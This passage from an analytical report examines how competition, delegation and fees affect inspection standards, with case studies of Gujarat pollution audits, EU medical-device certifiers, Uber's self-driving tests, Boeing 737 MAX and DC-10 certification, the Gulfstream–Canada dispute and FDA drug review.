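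Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an annual audit by a firm they chose and paid. The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the experiment, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

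The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

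Audit reports under the old system were very unreliable. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while back-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

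About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or ordered a utility cut-off in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Better inspection therefore raised the standard applied in practice only to the level at which the regulator was willing to punish violations.

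Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. The accuracy bonus has the best separate evidence because it started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Something else could have changed then, so this evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence for the whole package. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also helped by themselves. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant that still hired its own auditor later reported more accurately at such plants.

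The experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment, the two changes that ended plants' control over their auditors. Duflo and colleagues expect each part of the reform to depend on the others. A plant can bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody repeats the measurements, and an auditor who expects back-checks still benefits from a reputation for leniency if plants do the hiring.

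Gujarat's regulator added random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking by academic auditors to its rules in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the experiment.

### Medical devices in Europe

In the European Union, private inspectors decide whether many medical devices can go on sale, whereas emissions tests and pollution audits mostly concern cars and factories already in use. The maker of a pacemaker or a hip implant needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to check devices against EU law. Most notified bodies are private and compete for clients. A manufacturer can choose one in any member state, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU.

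Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, held such a certificate for its breast implants while filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. In that period it never had the implants tested and never looked at the business records, which might have shown what PIP was buying. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then some 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison.

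The scandal is better evidence that the written bar was low than that certifiers sell leniency, though it is often cited as proof of the second. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. PIP also deliberately deceived its certifier. A French appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, though negligence is different from going easy on a client to keep its business.

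A 2012 undercover investigation by the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* came closer to showing the mechanism. Reporters posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant, modelled on one its manufacturer had recalled, and found notified bodies willing to help them bring it to market.

The EU tightened the rules in 2017 with the Medical Devices Regulation, which took effect in 2021. Notified bodies had to qualify again, and experts from the European Commission and other member states joined the assessment. They must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifier, but they can't apply to two at once for the same approval and must disclose earlier refusals. These two rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient certifier.

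The EU extended the transition to its new medical device rules several times because notified bodies, which certify the devices, lacked capacity, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*. Each extension let devices with certificates from the old system stay on sale longer, so the bar applied in practice rose much more slowly than the written one.

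The European Parliament called for changes to the EU's medical device regulations in October 2024, and the Commission proposed them in December 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025), certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead carry out periodic, risk-based reviews. Manufacturers would also have more flexibility in the clinical evidence they use. The plan would reduce the involvement of notified bodies, and Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules* (2025) describes it as the most significant reform since the EU adopted the regulations.

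The motive is partly commercial. According to *Medical devices*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), the proposal belongs to a package meant to make Europe's health sector more competitive, and it followed an official evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. But a shortage of certifiers can also keep useful devices from patients, so the pressure to relax the rules is not only commercial.

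In December 2026 the reform was still not law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee had kept most of the Commission's text. The full Parliament planned to vote that month, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Member states adopted their own position on 8 December. That day TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned in its press release *Medizinprodukte* that this position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Its members earn money from such checks, so it has a financial interest in the outcome. It proposed lighter inspections for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety, instead of lower requirements for everyone.

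### Can inspectors compete without being lenient?

Europe's bottleneck is a good argument for having many inspectors. States that hand emissions tests to private firms expect better service and lower costs. An inspector can also win clients honestly by being quick, cheap or knowledgeable. The EU has drafted a separate regulation to harmonise notified bodies' timelines and their rules on price quotations, according to Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*. If manufacturers can compare notified bodies on speed and price, leniency may matter less when they choose one.

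New York did the opposite by fixing the price of a test, which removed one legitimate way to compete. The client's interests also matter. A car owner gains nothing from an accurate test, whereas an implant maker that fears lawsuits may want a certifier who finds defects before patients do. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, though the premium was clearly too small to keep auditors honest across the market.

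The theory is also inconclusive. In a model by Thanassoulis (2022), an economist at Warwick Business School, markets with many small competitors are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by specialising in a niche. The stations that Bennett and colleagues studied had little room to specialise, because they all sold the same test at the same price.

The Gujarat experiment kept several auditors in the market but assigned them to plants at random instead of letting the plants choose. More auditors wanted to join than there were plants to audit, and in the second year auditors could earn more by being accurate. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. Random assignment would be more awkward for a complex product that takes an inspector months to understand, and Duflo and colleagues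 suggest assigning the same inspector for longer than a year in such cases.

### Uber's move from California to Arizona

A company can also choose its regulator by moving. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco. Each car had an employee behind the wheel, but Uber did not have the permit that California requires for testing self-driving cars. Uber argued that the law did not cover cars that needed a person to monitor them. A week later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. Uber trucked them to Arizona the next day.

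Arizona required no special permit, and its governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed the company while criticising California for overregulation. States compete for jobs, investment and a reputation for being friendly to new technology, whereas notified bodies depend on fees from the companies they approve.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The employee at the wheel had been looking at a phone. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The board named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight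 of testing among the contributing factors.

Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Arizona programme in May. Arizona thus had the power to stop Uber's testing, but used it only after someone had died.

The case shows how easily a company can escape one state's power to stop it by moving to another. But staying in California might not have saved Herzberg. The California permit Uber obtained in March 2017 required neither a second employee in the car nor a government test of the software, so the same car with the same inattentive employee could have been on a California road.

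One death is also weak evidence about Arizona's rules in general. Traffic crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, and Uber's cars had driven perhaps 3 million. If they had been as safe as ordinary cars, the chance of a death by then would have been only 3% or 4%, so there is reason to suspect that Uber's testing was unusually dangerous. But Waymo, its main rival, was testing around Phoenix under the same state rules, and its cars had not killed anyone.

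California did not drop the permit requirement to win Uber back. Uber applied for the permit within three months of leaving, probably because it did not want to give up testing in its home state. A smaller state with less to offer might have found it harder to keep the requirement. Testing that idea would require crash rates per mile for many companies in strict and lenient states, adjusted for road difficulty.

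## Aircraft: when the manufacturer certifies its own design

Uber could leave a state whose permit rules it disliked, but an American aircraft maker can't avoid its regulator, because only the FAA can approve its designs. However, the FAA delegates most of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing's employees helped approve the 737 MAX this way in the 2010s, while the company was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

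### Type certification and delegation

A new design must meet the rules in force when the company applies for a type certificate. A company that modifies an older design can apply for an amended certificate instead. It then has to meet current rules only for the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect, and the FAA can excuse it from those rules too if compliance would add little safety or be impractical.

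The FAA has delegated some checks for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. Under a programme it created in 2005, a manufacturer runs a unit of employees who judge on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs comply. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives. An international panel that reviewed the MAX after the crashes counted 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw them.

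The case for delegation is that the engineers who designed an aircraft understand it best, and the FAA could not hire enough of them. The agency was supposed to delegate routine matters and keep control of anything new or risky. US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, so the system was not failing everywhere, but most passengers in that period flew in aircraft designed before the programme began.

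Much of the evidence about the MAX comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and it reads as one-sided and accusatory. Its most valuable evidence is Boeing's own emails, slides and meeting notes.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In a Boeing survey that month, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but the FAA already had reason for concern. Its 2015 settlement with Boeing, which resolved 13 enforcement investigations, barred the two most senior people in the delegation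 unit from advocating for the company. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing its staff warned that replacing checks before approval with audits afterwards would let unsafe designs into service.

### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing was leaning towards an entirely new aircraft. In January 2011 the head of its airliner business, James Albaugh, told employees that he didn't think the company would put new engines on the 737.

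American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for over a decade. That spring, its chief executive reportedly phoned Boeing's chief executive to say he was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. In July, American announced that it was ordering 260 Airbus jets and had committed to buying 100 re-engined 737s. Boeing launched the 737 MAX the next month. An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop and a new aircraft about $10 billion.

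The timing and the phone call are good evidence that competition determined what Boeing built, but they don't yet show that it lowered the safety bar. Airbus had also put new engines on an old design, and an old design can be safer than a new one because years of service have exposed its faults.

But the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new, larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail.

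Everyone on the programme knew about the schedule. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to mark milestones such as the first flight. In 2012 Boeing also cut 2,000 hours of work from retesting the aircraft's electronics to save money.

### Avoiding the simulator

Airlines that already flew 737s wanted their pilots to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive and keeps pilots from flying passengers. Boeing made avoiding that training a design objective. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and 191 options, so the discount could have cost Boeing about $391 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing's profit on each MAX at $12 million to $15 million, so the discount would have taken about 7% or 8% of that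 profit.

The objective then influenced the design. In 2013 an engineer asked for a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one, as on Boeing's 787. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. That June, employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorized representatives agreed.

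Cockpit warnings raised a similar problem. Since the 1980s, new airliners have usually had a central alerting system that ranks faults by urgency, so pilots know which to deal with first. In slides from June 2012, Boeing employees acknowledged that the 737's alerts would not meet the current rule. They proposed seeking an exception on the ground that compliance was impractical, and asked finance staff for help with "how to structure our cost story".

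The FAA granted Boeing the exception. Its rules allow a company to argue that a change costs more than it is worth, and pilots who fly several versions of the 737 benefit from similar cockpits. But Boeing was estimating the costs and benefits of a requirement it badly wanted to avoid. Some experts think a modern alerting system could have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

In August 2016 the FAA provisionally agreed that computer-based lessons were enough, and estimated they would take about two hours. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 then discouraged foreign airlines from doing more. In 2017 he talked one of them out of simulator training. Reporters later identified it as Lion Air, the Indonesian airline in the first crash.

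### How MCAS passed

The worse a system's failure would be, the more evidence an aircraft maker must produce about it. Under FAA guidance, a failure with "major" effects may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure must be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of its MCAS software in normal flight as major, so it could let MCAS rely on one sensor, a vane that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air.

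That rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to do so and found the result "catastrophic". According to the House committee, Boeing recorded the danger of such a slow reaction in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. None of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

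One pilot's slow response doesn't show how often pilots would fail to recover, but the rating was justified only if such failures were very rare. Suppose a false sensor reading activated MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours and one crew in 100 could not recover. The aircraft would then crash once in 10 million hours, 100 times as often as the limit for catastrophic failures allows.

The original MCAS operated mainly in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed, where it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. The chief project engineer who approved the change told committee staff he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test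 pilot had reacted so slowly.

Hours after that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign. The transportation department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff had known, but that key certification engineers had not. Within Boeing, an authorized representative had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, another representative raised concerns about faulty readings. Colleagues discounted the 2016 concerns, and the FAA did not hear of them.

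### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in a similar way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

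Boeing's design was one of several causes. On the Lion Air aircraft, a mechanic had just installed a faulty refurbished sensor, and the previous crew had not reported how they regained control. But airlines will always make some mistakes like these, and a system that can crash the aircraft should be safe even when they do.

In December 2018, between the two MAX crashes, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Officials said they lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft, and let it keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The estimate gave reason to doubt that the MAX met the standard for a new airliner, though there was a case for waiting, since 15 crashes over several decades implied a fairly small risk in any one month. The fix was not ready when the second MAX crashed.

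### Did the MAX comply with the rules?

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification of MCAS complied with FAA rules. A draft FAA review dated February 2019, between the two crashes, found no violations in how Boeing had certified the system. If that is correct, the written standard was too low, as the House committee also concluded. But in May 2019 the FAA's acting head acknowledged that MCAS should have counted as safety-critical.

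Experts disagreed about whether the amended certificate was to blame. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in 2020 that the experts it interviewed did not think a new certificate would have made the aircraft safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion completely wrong, saying that a new certificate would have required modern safety features such as the alerting system. The international panel found that the FAA had followed its process, but that the process did not adequately assess the combined effect of many separate changes on the pilots.

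Compliance is also not a full defence if the FAA lacked the facts. In January 2021 Boeing admitted to federal prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS while the agency was deciding on pilot training. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. A jury later acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors charged. In response to the House report, Boeing said publicly that it had learned hard lessons from the accidents and from its own mistakes.

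The case that competition lowered the safety bar is strongest for training and cockpit alerts, where Boeing cited cost and simulator training as reasons in its documents. It is weaker for the single sensor, which engineers accepted mainly because they expected pilots to handle a failure. The 787 also suggests that the certification system's weaknesses predated the competition with the A320neo. The FAA grounded the 787 in 2013 after two battery failures. Investigators found that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had not noticed the omission.

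By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the MAX crisis at nearly $19 billion. Counting only the Southwest clause, avoiding simulator training saved Boeing at most about 2% of that sum, so it was not worth even a 2% chance of such a crisis. In the testing game, a large enough penalty makes a firm test thoroughly, but the risk of a loss this large did not deter Boeing, probably because its decision-makers thought the risk was tiny or did not know about it.

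### The DC-10 cargo door

Something similar had happened almost half a century earlier. McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed were competing to sell two very similar three-engined airliners, the DC-10 and the L-1011. The market was too small for both to do well. The DC-10 entered service first, in August 1971, about eight months before the L-1011.

The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, so latches had to hold them shut against the pressure inside the aircraft. A ground worker could force the handle closed even if the latches had not fully engaged. If the door then blew out at altitude, the hold would lose pressure, and the higher pressure in the cabin above could collapse the floor, which carried the control cables. A door had already burst open and damaged the floor during a ground test in 1970.

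On 12 June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The crew landed with damaged controls, and all 67 people on board survived. Two weeks later Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage, warned in a memo that more doors would inevitably open and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers did not pass the warning on to McDonnell Douglas, partly because they feared having to pay for the repairs.

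The FAA's regional office had drafted an airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must obey. But the head of the FAA, John Shaffer, made a "gentlemen's agreement" by phone with the president of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division. The company would recommend modifications to airlines, and the FAA would not issue the order. On 3 March 1974 the rear cargo door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and the crash killed 346 people. Factory records indicated that McDonnell Douglas had modified the door before delivery, but the company had not actually finished the work.

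A mandatory order might not have prevented a false record, but it would probably have led to closer checks. The FAA made the door changes mandatory after the crash and in 1975 required stronger or better vented floors in wide-body aircraft.

The role of competition is harder to establish here than for the MAX. McDonnell Douglas had a motive to avoid a public order, which would have advertised the defect while Lockheed was courting the same airlines. But there is less direct evidence that this competition influenced Shaffer, and an official who trusted the company to make a quick repair might have made the same decision without it. In 2018, by contrast, the FAA issued an emergency order within days of the Lion Air crash. The order gave pilots instructions for responding to a faulty sensor, but FAA staff had deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft.

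### What raised the bar again

The FAA was late to use its authority to ground aircraft already in service. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union and Canada followed. When the FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, almost no other regulator still allowed it to fly.

Regulators usually accept a certificate from the manufacturer's home country after a limited review of their own. This saves work, but it had led regulators around the world to repeat the FAA's mistakes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now refused to rely on the FAA's approval of Boeing's changes. It reviewed the design separately and ran its own test flights in September 2020.

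The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, and pilots must now train in a simulator. The FAA let the MAX return in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021. EASA also got Boeing to commit to developing a third source of angle data, and it let pilots disable a false stall warning that shakes the control column. Europe had an interest in helping Airbus, but these measures addressed problems seen in the crashes, and Canada also wanted pilots to be able to silence the warning.

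In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act with support from both parties. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and cannot delegate decisions about critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. These provisions address the failures in the MAX case quite precisely, but they depend on the FAA having enough engineers to carry them out.

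### How firmly the new bar held

The 2020 law also barred the FAA from approving, after 27 December 2022, any airliner that lacked a modern alerting system. Boeing had expected to meet that deadline for the smallest and largest MAX versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, but fell behind. It argued that different alerts in different MAX models could confuse pilots, and its chief executive suggested that it might cancel the MAX 10. Many relatives of crash victims opposed an extension. Two days after the deadline, a new law exempted both models.

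In return, Congress required Boeing to add a better angle-of-attack system and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, much as EASA had wanted. Newly certificated 737s need these changes from October 2027 and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, as Ryan reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026). The alerting rule would never have applied to the MAX 8s and 9s already in service. Congress therefore lowered the bar for two models but raised it for the whole fleet, and the exchange may well have made passengers safer. It also showed other manufacturers that Congress might move a statutory deadline if enough orders depended on it.

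The second test concerned the system that keeps ice off the engine inlets. If pilots leave it on in dry air for more than about five minutes, the inlet can overheat and break apart. The FAA had let existing MAX aircraft keep flying as long as pilots switched the system off in time. In late 2023 Boeing asked for a temporary exemption to deliver the MAX 7 with the same defect. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted its bolts. Senators urged the FAA to refuse the exemption, and Boeing withdrew its request on 29 January.

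The accident made another request to rely on pilots' memories politically impossible, even though the missing bolts had nothing to do with engine ice and the merits of Boeing's technical argument had not changed since December.

The FAA returned delegated powers more gradually. In 2019 it took over the final inspection of each new MAX before delivery, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of this work, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks in issuing the certificates that confirm a finished aircraft matches its approved design. The change did not give Boeing new powers to approve designs. The FAA said it would free its inspectors to watch the production line.

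The FAA eventually certified both delayed models. It had certified the MAX 7 by late August 2026, according to Werner's *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification* (2026). It approved the MAX 10 on 20 October, after nearly 1,000 test flights. Ryan describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft to meet all the requirements of the 2020 law, though Congress had waived the alerting rule for it. The first MAX 10 is due to go to the Canadian airline WestJet in 2027, according to Werner's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* (2026).

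### Gulfstream jets and the trade dispute

Separate reviews by national regulators protect passengers when one regulator makes a mistake, but they also give governments something to bargain over. In January 2026 US President Donald Trump threatened to "decertify" Canadian-made aircraft and put a 50% tariff on them unless Canada approved business jets made by Gulfstream, an American company whose main Canadian competitor is Bombardier. ch-aviation's *Trump threatens to "decertify" Canadian aircraft* notes that the president had no direct legal mandate to do this.

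Canada had a safety reason for hesitating. The FAA had approved two Gulfstream models, the G700 and G800, on the condition that the company prove by the end of 2026 that they work properly when ice may form in the fuel system (Reynolds, 2026). John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, said in The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Transport Canada, the regulator, used to "rubber-stamp" aircraft that the FAA had certified, but examined them much more closely after the MAX crashes.

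Within weeks of the threat, Canada had certified all four models at issue: the G500 and G600 on 15 February (Morrison, 2026, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G500 and G600 jets*), and the G700 and G800 by 24 February (Reuters, 2026, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat*). Canada's transport minister rejected suggestions that political pressure had influenced the approvals.

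The evidence is mixed. Fliegerfaust's *Gulfstream certification* reports that Transport Canada approved a special technical condition for the G500 and G600 on 10 December 2025, before the threat, so those two models may already have been on the way to approval. The timing is more suspicious for the G700 and G800, because Canada approved them before Gulfstream's deadline for resolving the icing problem. But Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Transport Canada validates Gulfstream G500, G600, G700 and G800 certifications* (2026) reports that EASA had also certified the G700 and G800, so Canada was not accepting aircraft that only the FAA considered safe.

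Trump's accusation that Canada had blocked Gulfstream for ten years to protect Bombardier is weaker still, because the FAA did not certify the G500 until 2018 or the G800 until 2025. Canada's approvals did not end the dispute. After trade talks collapsed in August 2026, Trump repeated the accusation, and on 7 September he called for an end to Bombardier's sales in the United States.

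## Drugs: review deadlines, fees and how much evidence is enough

Drug regulators, like aviation regulators, can decline to follow each other's decisions. The most famous decision by the FDA, the US drug regulator, was its refusal to follow other countries on thalidomide. By 1960 doctors in West Germany, Britain and many other countries were prescribing the drug as a sedative and for morning sickness. That September the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier.

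### Thalidomide and the 1962 standard

A 1938 law required Merrell to submit evidence that thalidomide was safe, but allowed it to start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Kelsey thought the evidence was thin and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Merrell contacted her or her superiors about 50 times. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for months, and she asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. That November a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked the drug to missing and shortened limbs in newborns. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Merrell had already given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients.

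The thalidomide disaster led Congress to require proof that drugs work, although the drug's problem was safety and the old law had narrowly kept it off the American market. Much of the new law's content came from an older political campaign. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959 and objected to companies charging for useless products. His bill was struggling until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, and Congress passed it unanimously that October. Companies now needed "substantial evidence" of effectiveness and had to wait for the FDA's approval, however long that took.

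Competition among drug companies had not kept ineffective drugs off the market. The FDA applied the new standard to drugs that had gone on sale since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Patients who recover can't easily tell whether the drug, the placebo effect or time made them better, so companies had gained little by producing better evidence.

### Why the FDA wanted two trials

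The law defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA generally took the plural to mean more than one trial, each convincing on its own, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, but only about one chance in 1,600 of passing two. Requiring two successful trials also makes it harder to succeed by running more trials. A company that runs four trials of a useless drug has almost a 10% chance of at least one success, but less than a 0.4% chance of two or more.

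A second trial guards against flaws in how the first was run, as well as against luck. One larger trial can guard against luck equally well. Suppose a drug works, and each of two trials has an 80% chance of detecting it. Both will succeed 64% of the time. If the company instead puts all the same patients into one trial, and the FDA sets the pass mark so that a useless drug succeeds one time in 1,600, as it would with two trials, the large trial will detect the working drug 77% of the time. But adding patients doesn't correct a flawed measurement, or the bias introduced when doctors guess which patients are getting the drug. A second team working elsewhere is less likely to make the same mistake.

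### Fees and deadlines

By the 1970s critics were complaining of a "drug lag", because many new drugs reached British patients years before American ones. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them, though the decline had begun before the law. AIDS made the complaint urgent, and in October 1988 activists besieged the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

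Reviews were slow partly because the FDA had too few reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency promised to decide most of them by a deadline. The usual goals are now ten months for a standard review and six for a drug that might be a major improvement. For entirely new drugs, these periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete.

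*FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) reports that review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017. Annual fees rose from an average of $66 million in their first five years to $820 million in 2013–2017. By 2018, the fees covered about 80% of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs.

The FDA relies on fees from the drug companies it judges, but it doesn't have the same incentive to be lenient as a garage that tests its customers' cars. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States can't apply to a competing agency, so the FDA doesn't lose the next application by rejecting this one. The industry has more influence when it acts together, because Congress renews the fees every five years after the FDA and the companies have negotiated over goals.

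The FDA can also meet a deadline by rejecting the drug. The concern is that reviewers with an unanswered question will approve a drug when time runs out. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that after 1992, approvals bunched up in the weeks just before deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious.

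Companies withdraw few drugs for safety reasons, so the first estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. Moving a few drugs from one group to the other could change the result. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and they could not reproduce the finding. Carpenter and colleagues published a correction but stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and three other co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines, and suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

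Difficult drugs may take longer to review and also be riskier. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after missing its deadline, and difficulty alone should have made those at least as risky. This is moderately good evidence that deadlines let some problems through, but how many is very uncertain.

Faster reviews also helped patients. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the fee system's faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even assuming that the fee system was responsible for every safety withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody, they put the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than 56,000 years. The gains are less certain than this margin suggests, because they were estimated from drugs' monetary value to buyers, and people also pay for drugs that do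 little. The result is compatible with Carpenter's, because hiring more reviewers can speed up every decision even if some decisions made just before a deadline are worse.

### Approval on indirect measures

Also in 1992, the FDA began to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. A company can get it by showing that a drug has an effect on a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure such as tumour size or the amount of virus in the blood. The company must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that the surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. For traditional approval, scientists must already have validated the surrogate.

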